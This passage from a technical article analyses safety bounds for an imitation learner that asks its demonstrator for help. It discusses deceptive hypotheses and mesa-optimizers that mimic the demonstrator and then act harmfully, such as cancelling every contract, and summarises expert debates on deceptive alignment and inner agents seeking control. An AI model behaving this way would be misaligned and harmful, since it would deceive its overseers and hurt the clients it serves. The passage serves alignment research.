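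If θ sums to at most 5 over every possible history, no event becomes more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely. A lawsuit that follows one in a million of the demonstrator's correspondences would then follow at most one in 6,700 of the imitator's. This is a large increase, but the average-performance guarantee for cloning allowed a factor of more than ten thousand.

The sum of θ is also roughly the number of queries, and 5 queries is very few. The travel agency's imitator averaged about 487 per run. A summed θ of that size corresponds to a factor between 10¹⁴⁶ and 10²¹², so the multiplication argument cannot explain why no client left. Much of the gap between this factor and the observed result arises because the argument multiplies by the full 1 + θ at every step. An event becomes that much more likely only if it consists entirely of actions whose probability the minimum rule passes on in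 full, like A in the table. An event that needs a few B replies may well become less likely.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* asked whether the method could limit a catastrophe's probability to 1 + ε times what it is under the demonstrator, for a small ε. By the argument above, a factor of 1.01 would require θ to sum to about 0.01 over the imitator's remaining life, or roughly one query in a hundred lifetimes. One of the paper's authors replied that he thought such a guarantee was possible but had not proved it. He was 75 per cent confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique and not in the algorithm. The deterministic case partly supports him, because the algorithm there imitates the demonstrator perfectly even though the factors in the proof can reach 2⁹⁹⁹ with 1,000 candidates.

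### Convergence to the demonstrator

To turn the multiplication argument into a theorem, Cohen and colleagues need a limit on θ. They prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions.

Their theorem on convergence follows almost at once. When the true policy is in the plausible set, the demonstrator's probabilities sum to one, the minimums sum to 1 − θ, and no minimum exceeds her probability for the same action. The differences between the two, summed over all actions, therefore come to exactly θ. In the table they are 0 for A and 0.2 for B. So the limit on the cubes of θ is also a limit on the cubes of this gap. Given that the true policy stays in the set for ever, the expected sum of the cubed gaps over all time is at most

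s/(1 − α/w).

An infinite sum can be finite only if its terms approach zero, so the imitator's own choices come to match the demonstrator's. The theorem does not give a time by which this happens. Eventual agreement is also not enough for safety, because the imitator could lose every client in the first month and imitate perfectly after that.

### Divergence over a whole history

The theorem on the KL divergence from the imitator's distribution of histories to the demonstrator's covers the early mistakes as well. No action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely, so the divergence at a single step is at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ. In the table above, θ is 0.2 and the divergence is about 0.053. The divergence over a whole history is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps, so a limit on the sum of θ would limit it too.

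The available limit is on the sum of the cubes of θ, which can be finite even when the sum of θ is not. For example, if θ is 1/√k at step k, the cubes never sum to more than about 2.6. The sum of θ, however, is about 62 after 1,000 steps and about 2,000 after a million, and it grows without bound.

The worst case for a given sum of cubes is a θ that is the same at every step. If the cubes sum to s over t steps, each θ is then (s/t)^(1/3), and the sum of θ is t^(2/3) s^(1/3). (Cohen and colleagues' outline of their proof puts this growth at t², but the inequality they derive has t^(2/3).) Given that the true policy stays in the set, the divergence over the first t steps is therefore at most

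s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

This bound divided by t shrinks towards zero, so the average divergence per step disappears in the long run, though the total may keep growing. Another commenter on the forum post asked how much data would bring the divergence down to a chosen small value, and was told that no amount of data brings this bound close to zero.

### Preserving unlikeliness

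Cohen and colleagues' main theorem, "Preserving Unlikeliness", applies to any event whose occurrence is determined by the first t steps. Let p be the event's probability when the demonstrator acts throughout. Let x be the probability, with the imitator in place, that the event happens and the true policy has stayed in the plausible set. The theorem gives an upper bound on x in terms of p.

If the sum of θ could never exceed some fixed number, x would be at most a fixed multiple of p. But the limit on the cubes applies only to an average over all histories, so the sum of θ can be much larger in some of them. If θ sums to 5 on average, one history in ten could still have a sum of 50, and there the factor could be as large as e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. An unlikely event may consist of exactly these histories. For instance, a correspondence that ends in a lawsuit may be one in which the client keeps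 raising questions that the plausible policies answer differently.

The proof has to allow for this possibility. If the event has probability x, the average sum of cubes within it can be as high as s/x, since all the querying might be concentrated there. For an event with a 1 per cent chance, that is a hundred times s. By the same step as before, the average sum of θ within the event is at most (t²s/x)^(1/3). Dividing the imitator's probability by the corresponding factor has to give no more than the demonstrator's probability, so

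x × exp(−(t²s/x)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

This inequality has x on both sides. Solving it gives the bound in the form that Cohen and colleagues state:

x ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

For a fixed t and a very small p, the right-hand side is close to t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/p). It goes to zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough for the demonstrator stay unlikely for the imitator. But it shrinks slowly, because ln(1/p) is proportional to the number of zeros after the decimal point in p. Making the bound a thousand times smaller takes ten times as many zeros. Mathematicians call this dependence polylogarithmic.

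It comes from the two weaknesses together. The limit applies to the cubes of θ, so the sum of θ can grow with t, which puts t² into the formula. The limit also holds only on average, so x appears on both sides of the inequality, and solving for x leaves only powers of a logarithm instead of the desired multiple of p.

### The bound in numbers

A limit on a probability is useful only if it is below one. Setting x to 1 in the inequality shows that this requires

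p < exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)).

In a small problem with 2 actions, w = 0.01, α = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, s = 2 × 10¹² × 2,412, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, and (t²s)^(1/3) is about 17 million. The demonstrator's probability of the event has to be below about 10 to the power −7.3 million.

The theorem's bound on an event falls just below one when p, the event's probability under the demonstrator's policy, is 10 to the power −7.3 million. For the bound to reach 1 per cent, p has to fall to about 10 to the power −34 million. It is hard to find an event with a nonzero probability that small. If the demonstrator gave each of 1,000 successive actions a chance of one in a million, the whole sequence would have a probability of 10 to the power −6,000, which is still far too high for the bound to be informative.

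A much simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. The query probability cannot exceed one, so each step contributes a factor of at most 2, and x is at most 2ᵗp. The table shows how small p must be at 1,000 steps for each argument to show that x is less than one.

| Argument | Demonstrator's probability must be below |
|---|---|
| θ never sums to more than 5 | 1/148 |
| θ is at most 1 at each step | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |
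| Preserving Unlikeliness | about 10^(−7.3 million) |

The result in the first row depends on an assumption that nobody has proved for this imitator. The theorem in the last row gives a stronger guarantee than the simple argument in the second row only after about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ steps. The divergence theorem is also weaker than the simple argument at 1,000 steps, where it allows a divergence of about 17 million, compared with about 693.

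These figures come from the proof, and the imitator may behave much better than they suggest. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* says the bounds could probably be much tighter and asks readers to help improve them. The theorem establishes that a limit exists, but designers cannot use it to calculate the risk of a lawsuit until someone tightens the bounds.

### Actions the demonstrator would never take

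These large numbers don't matter for events that are impossible with the demonstrator in charge, such as a restaurant without a star for the client who always needs one. Any multiple of zero is zero, so such an event stays impossible as long as the true policy is in the plausible set. This holds for any query probability and from the first step, when the imitator has almost no information. Cohen and colleagues observe that a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something.

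The probability has to be exactly zero, though. If one in a billion of a sales representative's emails would promise a feature the software lacks, only the multiplicative limit applies.

This whole argument depends on the true policy staying in the plausible set. If it drops out, the theorems give no bound, so the full guarantee for any event is the bound on x plus α/w, the chance that this happens. In the small problem above, that adds 1 per cent. Losing the true policy might not cause harm, since the policies left in the set may be harmless too. But the proof does not rule out harm, and 1 per cent is ten thousand times the chance of the one-in-a-million lawsuit.

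The designers can reduce the failure chance by lowering α. To bring it down to one in a million with w = 0.01, they would need α = 10⁻⁸. The cube root of s is proportional to 1/α, so the exponent in the Preserving Unlikeliness bound would grow ten-thousandfold, and p would have to be below about 10 to the power −73 billion. For rare events, a smaller α therefore lowers the failure chance but weakens the bound. For events that the demonstrator makes impossible, only the failure chance matters, so a smaller α improves the guarantee, though it requires more queries.

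### Guarantees that assume bounded loss

Most theorems about learning don't provide even a weak limit of this kind. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about earlier theory on imitation learning, in which the loss is bounded.

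Suppose an imitator raises the chance of one event from 1 to 2 per cent and the chance of another from one in a billion to 1 per cent. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, each change adds at most about 0.01 to the expected loss, so the two count as equally serious in a theorem about expected loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second is much worse. People tolerate events that have a one-in-ten chance, but they act to keep the chance of devastating ones well below 1 per cent. An event that a careful demonstrator has kept to one in a billion may therefore be far more harmful than ordinary events. If its harm is a billion units, the expected harm rises from 1 unit to 10 million.

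A multiplicative limit avoids the problem because it needs no scale for losses. If no event becomes more than 148 times as likely, the expected loss grows at most 148-fold, even if one disaster is a billion times as bad as losing a client. This would be a strong reason to prefer such a limit if the proof supplied a fixed factor, but Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker theorem. Its limit falls so slowly as p shrinks that a large enough loss could still outweigh it. The theorem therefore needs no cap on losses, but it doesn't limit the expected loss.

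*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety guarantee on total reward instead. Its agent can also ask a mentor, and it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. The paper proves that the agent's number of queries and its regret, the reward it loses by having to learn, both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Losing a client for good lowers the reward at every later step, so the total loss grows in proportion to time. Regret can grow more slowly than that only if the chance of such a lasting loss shrinks towards zero as the time horizon lengthens. This guarantee protects against disasters that lower the reward, while the theorem on preserving unlikeliness also covers events that nobody thought to include in the reward.

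## How often the imitator must ask

The safety theorems depend on the query theorem, which limits the expected sum of θ³ to |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12). This bound is also the only limit Cohen and colleagues prove on the demonstrator's workload. Each step with θ at 0.1 or more adds at least 0.001 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most a thousand times the bound. The bound still allows the imitator to keep asking forever, as long as it asks less and less often.

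The bound is far too large to be useful for planning. For the travel agency simulation, which has 17 possible actions (sixteen combinations of answers, plus doing nothing), the theorem's bound on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the candidates start with equal prior weight. The actual sum was probably no higher than about 487, the average number of queries, because θ³ is never larger than θ. The theorem's merit is that it holds for every demonstrator on the list and every environment.

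### Why the theorem limits cubes

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which a forecaster predicts a sequence and sees every outcome. At each step, the forecaster ranks the candidate models by posterior weight and takes the weighted average of the top n. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected sum of this average's squared errors over all time is at most 6/w + 3.

The 1/w arises because the average is over a group whose membership changes. Let each model's score be its prior weight times the probability it gave to the whole sequence so far. After the next outcome, a different group of n models may have the highest scores, so the top group's total score, summed over every possible next outcome, is at least its present score and often a little more. Summed over all models and all sequences of a given length, the scores come to 1, so these surpluses can never total more than 1. The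 top group's score is always at least the true model's score, which is w times the sequence's true probability. The surpluses, each divided by the group's score at that point, therefore have an expected total of at most 1/w.

The full Bayes mixture always contains the same models and has no such surplus. Its total error grows only with ln(1/w), where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is one in a million, ln(1/w) is about 14, while 1/w is a million.

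The next step goes from the averages to the individual models. The average of the top n differs from the average of the top n − 1 only by the nth model. If that model has a share φ of the group's weight, its error on any outcome is

(eₙ − (1 − φ)eₙ₋₁)/φ,

where eₙ and eₙ₋₁ are the errors of the two averages. A plausible model has a φ of at least α, so its squared error is at most 2/α² times the sum of the squares of eₙ and eₙ₋₁. Over all time, that comes to at most 4(6/w + 3)/α², which is (24/w + 12)/α². At most 1/α models can be plausible, and this supplies the third factor of 1/α.

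The minimum rule's error on an action is always the error of one of these models, so the same limit applies. The missing probability θ is the sum of the errors over all actions, and the square of a sum of |A| numbers is at most |A| times the sum of their squares. Therefore, for a forecaster who sees every outcome, the expected sum of θ² is at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. A disagreement that would add θ² to the forecaster's total adds an average of θ³ to the imitator's. If θ is 0.1, the forecaster's total rises by 0.01 at every step, but the imitator's rises by only 0.001 on average, because it learns nothing at about nine steps out of ten. Disagreement at that level can therefore last ten times as long. Cohen and colleagues call their proof of the theorem fairly circuitous and are unsure whether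 the dependence on α can be improved.

### Choosing the threshold

The designers want α far below w, because the chance of losing the true policy can be as high as α/w. But the query bound contains α⁻³, so every tenfold reduction in α makes it a thousand times larger. The table shows both quantities for a problem with two actions.

| Prior weight w | Threshold α | Chance of losing the true policy, at most | Bound on the sum of θ³ |
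|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10% | 5 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 5 × 10³¹ |

If the designers hold the failure chance at 1 per cent, α has to shrink along with w. The bound then grows with the fourth power of 1/w, because α contributes three powers and w contributes one. In the table, making w ten thousand times smaller makes the bound 10¹⁶ times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this quartic dependence a weakness of their approach.

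Nobody knows w, because a designer who could pick out the true policy would not need an imitator. Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on estimating it. Guessing too high is dangerous because it can void the guarantee. For example, if a designer believes that w is 10⁻² and sets α to 10⁻⁴, but w is really 10⁻⁵, then α/w is 10 and the guarantee no longer holds. Guessing ten times too low only makes the bound on queries a thousand times larger than it needed to be.

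A very low threshold can require far fewer queries than this cubic growth suggests when the candidates differ as plainly as they did in the travel agency example. There, the number of answers needed to exclude a typical rival grew only with the logarithm of 1/α, so lowering α from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴ would have doubled it.

### Training before the imitator starts

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the effect of the quartic term on the number of queries. The designers could have the demonstrator choose every action for the first N steps, then use the resulting posterior weights as the new prior. If half the candidate policies confidently predict one action and half another, the demonstrator's choice nearly doubles the weight of the true policy.

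With 2²⁰ (about a million) equally weighted deterministic candidates, ten such choices would raise w from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. If the designers raised α in proportion, the query bound would fall by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The travel agency behaved much like this. In the run Cohen and colleagues describe, one of the 531,441 candidates had about 80 per cent of the weight by step 1,000, after a few hundred requests.

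They also give a case in which the remedy fails. Many candidates agree with the true policy almost everywhere, but one disagrees at the first step, another at the second, and so on. Each answer then removes only one candidate, so with a million candidates, a thousand answers would raise w by 0.1 per cent.

The designers also have to know how far to raise α. If every candidate is deterministic and all started with equal weight, they can count the survivors, and w is one divided by the number of survivors. With a stochastic demonstrator, they can see how concentrated the posterior has become, but the candidate with the most weight may be wrong, so raising α because of that weight could exclude the true policy.

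### Deceptive hypotheses

Much of the debate about the method concerns candidates like those in the bad case for initial training, even though that case looks artificial. A deceptive hypothesis is a candidate policy that predicts the demonstrator correctly until a chosen moment and then predicts something harmful. A list as broad as all linear-time programs must contain some, because for any program that predicts the sales representative well, there is another that does the same for 10,000 emails and then predicts that she will cancel every contract. Both programs give her actions the same probabilities until then, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factors, and no amount of training before that point can change the ratio between the weights.

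Some programs may also contain goal-directed processes, which alignment researchers call mesa-optimizers. Keeping harmful ones out of a trained system is part of the inner alignment problem, from which *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* takes its title. Commenting on that post, Rohin Shah explained why the problem arises even for a perfect Bayesian. Updating selects among models, some of which may be optimizers themselves, and it can select the wrong one. A later forum post, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), makes the same argument about any powerful search. A rich list of programs contains harmful mesa-optimizers, some of which predict very well, so a search for good predictors may find one.

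Restricting the list to fast programs does not exclude them. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that a human brain can do only a fixed amount of processing for each output. A program can therefore reason about as well as a person and still run in linear time. If the demonstrator is human, any limit strict enough to exclude human-like reasoning would probably exclude the true policy too.

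The minimum rule deals with deceptive hypotheses without identifying them. Suppose the honest policy and 99 deceptive ones each have 1 per cent of the weight. All of them match the demonstrator until a certain client writes. The deceptive policies then give probability 1 to cancelling his contract, and the honest policy gives it zero. The Bayes mixture would cancel the contract with probability 0.99. Under the minimum rule with α = 10⁻⁴, every action gets zero probability from at least one policy, so θ is 1 and the imitator asks. The demonstrator answers the client as she normally would, and all 99 deceptive policies lose their weight at once. A deceptive policy can agree with the honest one or force a query, but it cannot make the imitator take an action to which the honest policy gives zero probability.

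Koen Holtman, another commenter, wondered how queries could become rare and still come in time. Cohen answered that they become infrequent but remain well timed. A deceptive hypothesis that matches the honest policy for years causes no queries during those years, then causes one at the moment it departs from that policy.

This protection requires the honest policy to be in the plausible set. Holtman considered 10¹⁰ equally weighted candidates that all behave alike until a particular moment. With α = 10⁻⁴, the honest candidate has a one in a million chance of being in the set, and training cannot raise that chance. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the set includes every candidate, but the query bound for two actions then exceeds 10⁴¹.

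### Christiano's construction

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, showed in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the very large bound on queries is partly unavoidable and not just the result of a loose proof. His example has N deterministic hypotheses, one correct and the rest harmful, and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the harmful hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single harmful hypothesis predicts something other than the correct action, and all the remaining hypotheses predict the correct one.

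At every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. Usually that hypothesis is wrong, but at one decision it is the only correct one. With N = 1,000, a learner that follows the majority without asking is right at 999 decisions and causes a catastrophe at the other. The learner can't identify that decision beforehand, so it has to ask at every one.

Cohen pointed out that the symmetry is imperfect, because harmful hypotheses drop out as the demonstrator answers. If the dangerous decision comes halfway through, her answer there eliminates all the harmful hypotheses that remain. The learner would need about N/2 queries on average and N − 1 at worst. But Cohen accepted that the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w, and added that his proven bound was worse. With 1,000 candidates, the worst case is 999 queries, which equals the limit for deterministic demonstrators.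 A better analysis of the minimum rule therefore could not lower that limit without further assumptions about the candidates.

Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a person. The number 1/w would then have about 30 trillion digits.

### A logarithmic phase

Cohen replied that real candidates would not drop out one at a time, at least at first. If the imitator first observes a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of the wrong models with more weight than the true one to have predicted a different paragraph. As long as each answer removes a fixed share of the wrong models, the number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of 1/w. For Christiano's w, that would still mean 10¹⁴ halvings, which would take about three million years at one per second. However, a paragraph can rule out far more than half of the alternatives.

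Once this phase ends, the remaining models all predict the demonstrator well, and the true policy's weight among them depends only on how it compares with the deceptive hypotheses. If the deceptive hypotheses together outweigh the true policy a thousand to one, Cohen expected the rest of the process to take at most about a thousand queries, which he did not think was very bad.

Fewer queries could be enough, because one answer eliminates every hypothesis that errs at that step. Cohen expected many deceptive hypotheses to err at the same time, since some moments matter much more than others. Christiano was not persuaded. He also objected that if safety depends mainly on the logarithmic phase, that phase needs its own theorem, and the query theorem does not supply one. Cohen agreed, but feared that any formal version would only restate his argument mathematically as an assumption.

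They also counted queries differently. Christiano asked how many the imitator needs in total, while Cohen asked what share of steps require one in the long run. By Cohen's measure, a thousand queries over a million steps is a success, even if every one was necessary to prevent harm.

### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a different rule that builds the comparison between honest and deceptive hypotheses into the algorithm. She assumed two possible actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The designers need two numbers: δ, a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and ε, an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all the harmful ones. They first discard every hypothesis that weighs less than δ. At each step, p₀ is the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict action 0, and p₁ is the total for action 1. The learner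 then

- takes action 0 if p₀ is more than p₁ + ε, or if p₁ is zero;
- takes action 1 if p₁ is more than p₀ + ε, or if p₀ is zero;
- asks the demonstrator otherwise.

The margin of ε prevents the harmful hypotheses from changing the outcome. If p₀ leads by more than ε, it would still lead without any of the harmful hypotheses that predict 0.

Two stages make up the cost. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. That can happen roughly log₂(1/ε) times before the surviving weight is down to about ε. From then on, each answer removes at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least δ, so roughly ε/δ further queries are possible. The total is on the order of

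log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 2⁻¹⁰ and δ is 2⁻²⁰, the first stage takes about 10 queries and the second about 1,024. An imitator that had to take every hypothesis above δ into account separately might need a million. If ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰, however, the second stage could take about 10³⁰ queries, which would take a demonstrator 40 trillion years to answer at a billion per second.

Kosoy's rule requires fewer queries because its guarantee is weaker. Suppose p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.3 and ε is 0.001. Her learner takes action 0 without asking, although more than a third of the surviving weight is against it. If the true hypothesis is in that minority, the learner does something the demonstrator would not have done. Under the minimum rule, the learner would ask if all of these hypotheses were in the plausible set. Kosoy has to assume that a predictor is safe as long as no harmful hypothesis influences it, and she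 said she would like a formal justification for this. Earlier in the same discussion, she had noted a reason to doubt it, which is that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

Christiano agreed that her rule settles how many queries a Bayesian learner needs when the demonstrator is deterministic. For a stochastic demonstrator, he expected the number to grow with ε²/δ², because harmful hypotheses could differ from the honest one by small shifts in probability, which take many answers to detect. The example above that needed a thousand queries would then need a million. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over at all. A stochastic learner's query probability can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, which is impossible for a deterministic learner because its query probability is always 0 or 1. Christiano was also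 concerned about computing time, since a learner that keeps ε/δ hypotheses under consideration has to run all of them.

### How much deceptive hypotheses might weigh

How often the imitator must ask now depends on ε/δ, the weight of the harmful hypotheses relative to the true one. Under a prior that halves with every bit of program length, a deceptive program that is 100 bits shorter than the honest one has 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, a difference of 100 bits, or one part in ten billion, would not be surprising.

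Cohen observed that a single deceptive program requires only one query, however large its weight, because one answer that contradicts it rules it out. Christiano replied that one such program implies many others. If it is 100 bits shorter than the honest program, there are around 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill the spare bits, and every resulting program still has at least as much weight as the honest one. Filling the bits with junk would not add queries, since the same answer rules out all programs that behave identically, but Christiano noted that the bits could also do something useful.

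Cohen's best guess was that the honest program is shorter than the deceptive ones. A deceptive program has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that predicts the demonstrator should be shorter than the whole. In the simplest case, if every deceptive program were the honest program plus extra instructions, all of them together would weigh no more than the honest one. Each extra bit halves the weight, and in a language where every program marks its own end, the weights of all possible additions sum to at most one. The ratio of deceptive to honest weight can be large only if deceptive programs reach the honest predictions by a shorter route.

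Christiano thought a deceptive program might be shorter than an honest one. A short program can generate a much longer one and run it, so a part of a program can be longer than the whole. A deceptive program might also contain a better way of reasoning about the world than the designers' prior, and use it to find the right predictions with fewer bits. Cohen would answer that an honest program could use the same reasoning. Christiano considered this the central question, and said that if Cohen were right, the designers could just use the simplest model that fits the data.

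*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* agrees with Christiano about what can be proved. It says nobody knows how to prove the claim that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex than a benign hypothesis because it needs goals and a way to plan in addition to its predictions. If the program must predict a person with goals and plans, even an honest program has to describe goals and planning, and a deceptive one may need little more. The post also warns against relying on simplicity for safety. A good prior makes it likely that one of the shortest programs is right, but the very shortest may be wrong, and rare errors can be catastrophic if they occur at the worst moments.

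Kosoy suggested changing the prior. To predict a demonstrator, a hypothesis must describe the world and give a rule for finding her actions in it, and a deceptive hypothesis might save bits on the rule. If the rule is easy to compute, Kosoy's prior would not penalize its length up to a large limit. A shorter rule would then bring no advantage. Christiano feared that deceptive hypotheses could exploit any imperfection in such a prior. Kosoy thought most imperfections would affect ε and δ about equally and so barely change their ratio.

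### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the worry is misplaced for advanced imitators, whether or not they ask for help. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they had. An imitator that gained such control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so anyone who expects this from a highly accurate imitator needs a rigorous argument. The paper examines six arguments and rejects them all. Four involve a process inside the imitator that pursues its own aims.

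Christiano's 2016 argument is the closest to the dispute over weights. It concerns hypotheses in which the imitator's data is produced by intelligent beings who care about worlds where an imitator's decisions matter. Such a hypothesis might save bits, because there are fewer important places than places in general. Cohen and Hutter reply that an honest hypothesis can save the same bits by describing the data as coming from an important place, without mentioning any beings. Both hypotheses still have to specify which important place it is, and describing the beings takes extra bits. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

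Kosoy argued similarly in 2021 that a very high ratio would mean we are probably already living in such a simulation. She withdrew the argument after deciding that the simulation hypothesis could have an advantage for an AI that it lacks for us, since it would explain why the AI is at such a consequential point. Cohen and Hutter's shortcut for honest hypotheses answers this better than the appeal to our own lives does, because it lets those hypotheses explain the same fact.

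Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a good predictor needs an inner process to decide where to direct its attention, and that this process might seek control of the outside world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that the process has only observed its choices affecting the computation around it, so the simplest account of its situation gives it no way to influence anything else. Yudkowsky also argued that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. They agree, but point out that a planner outputs a list of actions, and that the imitator uses this list only to predict what a person will do.

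The fourth argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, in which an inner agent imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter say that during training such an agent would only have to approve the output of whichever part does the imitating. A constant could do that as well, so they expect training to replace the agent with something simpler. They also note that the examples in the 2019 paper concern systems that learn from reward, and that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception could happen.

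These replies make a large ratio less plausible, but Cohen and Hutter do not estimate how many bits simpler the honest explanation is, which Kosoy's rule requires. They also do not claim certainty, and they acknowledge that Christiano considered his own argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build, so the two sides are closer than the length of the dispute suggests.

The dispute also affects how useful the method is. If honest programs are much simpler than deceptive ones, the imitator needs few queries, but an ordinary imitator that followed the simplest adequate program would already avoid the deceptive ones. Cohen told Christiano in 2021 that he expected this to be the case and worked on inner alignment in case he was wrong. If deceptive programs are 100 bits simpler, the method is badly needed but requires too many queries to be practical. Asking for help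 is most valuable as a defence against deception between these extremes, where harmful hypotheses outweigh the honest one by a factor of perhaps a few thousand.

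## Conditions for safe deployment

An imitator that seldom asks the demonstrator for help is safe only if it asks at the right moments. The proofs that it does so assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The setting also assumes that the demonstrator can answer whenever the imitator asks and that the demonstrator's own behaviour is acceptable.

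### When every candidate misses the same cue

Suppose the software company offers trial licences. The sales representative looks up each client's country and never sends a licence to one under trade sanctions. One request in a thousand comes from such a country. The imitator's record includes the country, but neither of its two candidate policies uses it. One policy sends the licence with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.99, and both decline otherwise. The policies start with equal weight, and α is 0.001.

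After the representative has granted 100 ordinary requests, the weights are about 0.71 and 0.29, so both policies are plausible. Under the minimum rule, the imitator sends a licence with probability 0.99, declines with probability 0.001 and asks with probability 0.009. These probabilities are the same when a request comes from a sanctioned country, so the imitator will almost certainly send the licence, although the representative would never do so. The guarantee for actions she would never take does not apply, because her true policy was never on the list.

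The imitator gains little if it happens to query the demonstrator about a sanctioned client. She declines, and the weights shift to about 0.20 and 0.80, but the imitator learns only that she is a little stricter with everyone. Both policies remain plausible, so the imitator still sends the next sanctioned client a licence with probability 0.99.

Testing the candidates' accuracy may not reveal that one is missing either. The first candidate predicts one refusal in a thousand, which is exactly the demonstrator's refusal rate. The error would show up only if someone sorted her answers by country, and a person who thought of doing that could have already added the missing candidate.

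Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found a similar blind spot in an agent that had learned from reward, not by imitation. They trained it to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. The agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on the test levels.

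Trinh and colleagues tested five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next move as ways to decide when it should ask for help. All five improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than any of the five measures, and about as well as a separate detector of unusual observations.

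To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The controller given the screen image had the agent ask 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal representation had it ask 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, mostly near ledges. They took this as a sign that the representation did not include the coin. If so, no measure of uncertainty computed from it could have reacted to the coin.

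Random queries might also help imitators. If the imitator handed over an extra 1 per cent of steps at random, the chance that the representative sees a given sanctioned request would rise from 0.9 to about 1.9 per cent. The imitator would still send about 52 illegal licences, on average, before she saw a sanctioned request. Random help works better in CoinRun because an early hint can still steer the agent to the coin. In the sales office, random queries would mainly give a person evidence to review.

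A broader list is the more obvious remedy. The list of all linear-time programs contains many that check the country, and *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that an imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. But a broader list usually gives the true policy a smaller prior weight, which sharply raises the bound on the number of queries.

### Candidates that are only approximately right

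Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the need to choose α well as the two main weaknesses of their results. They expect any computational model of a demonstrator to differ somewhat from the real one. They don't analyze the case where the list contains only approximations of the demonstrator, but they think it plausible that if the best approximation produces certain bad events with low probability, the imitator will too.

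The conjecture offers no protection in the licence example, where even the best approximation sends licences to sanctioned countries. The safest approximation also might not stay in the plausible set. Suppose a third candidate handles sanctions perfectly but predicts the wording of the representative's emails slightly worse than the 0.999 candidate does, which adds 0.01 to its log-loss per request. Handling sanctions correctly lowers its log-loss by only about 0.0079 per request, because sanctioned requests are so rare. If the representative answers the first 10,000 requests herself as initial training, the candidate that ignores sanctions is then favoured by more than a billion to one on average. With α at 0.001, the safer candidate has typically dropped out of the plausible set after about 3,300 requests.

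Less initial training would have been better here. As long as both candidates remain plausible, they disagree about every sanctioned request, so the imitator almost always queries the demonstrator about it. Each refusal then multiplies the safer candidate's relative weight by 1,000. Initial training can greatly reduce queries when the true policy is on the list, but it can remove the most useful candidate when the true policy isn't.

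Rohatgi and colleagues showed that log-loss cloning can also miss the best candidate when realizability fails. They did not study the minimum rule, but posterior weights rank candidates by the same loss, adjusted for the prior.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy proposed dropping the requirement that one of the candidate policies match the demonstrator exactly. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory she has helped to develop, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. A hypothesis can therefore leave unspecified the parts of the world that the learner lacks the computing power to model.

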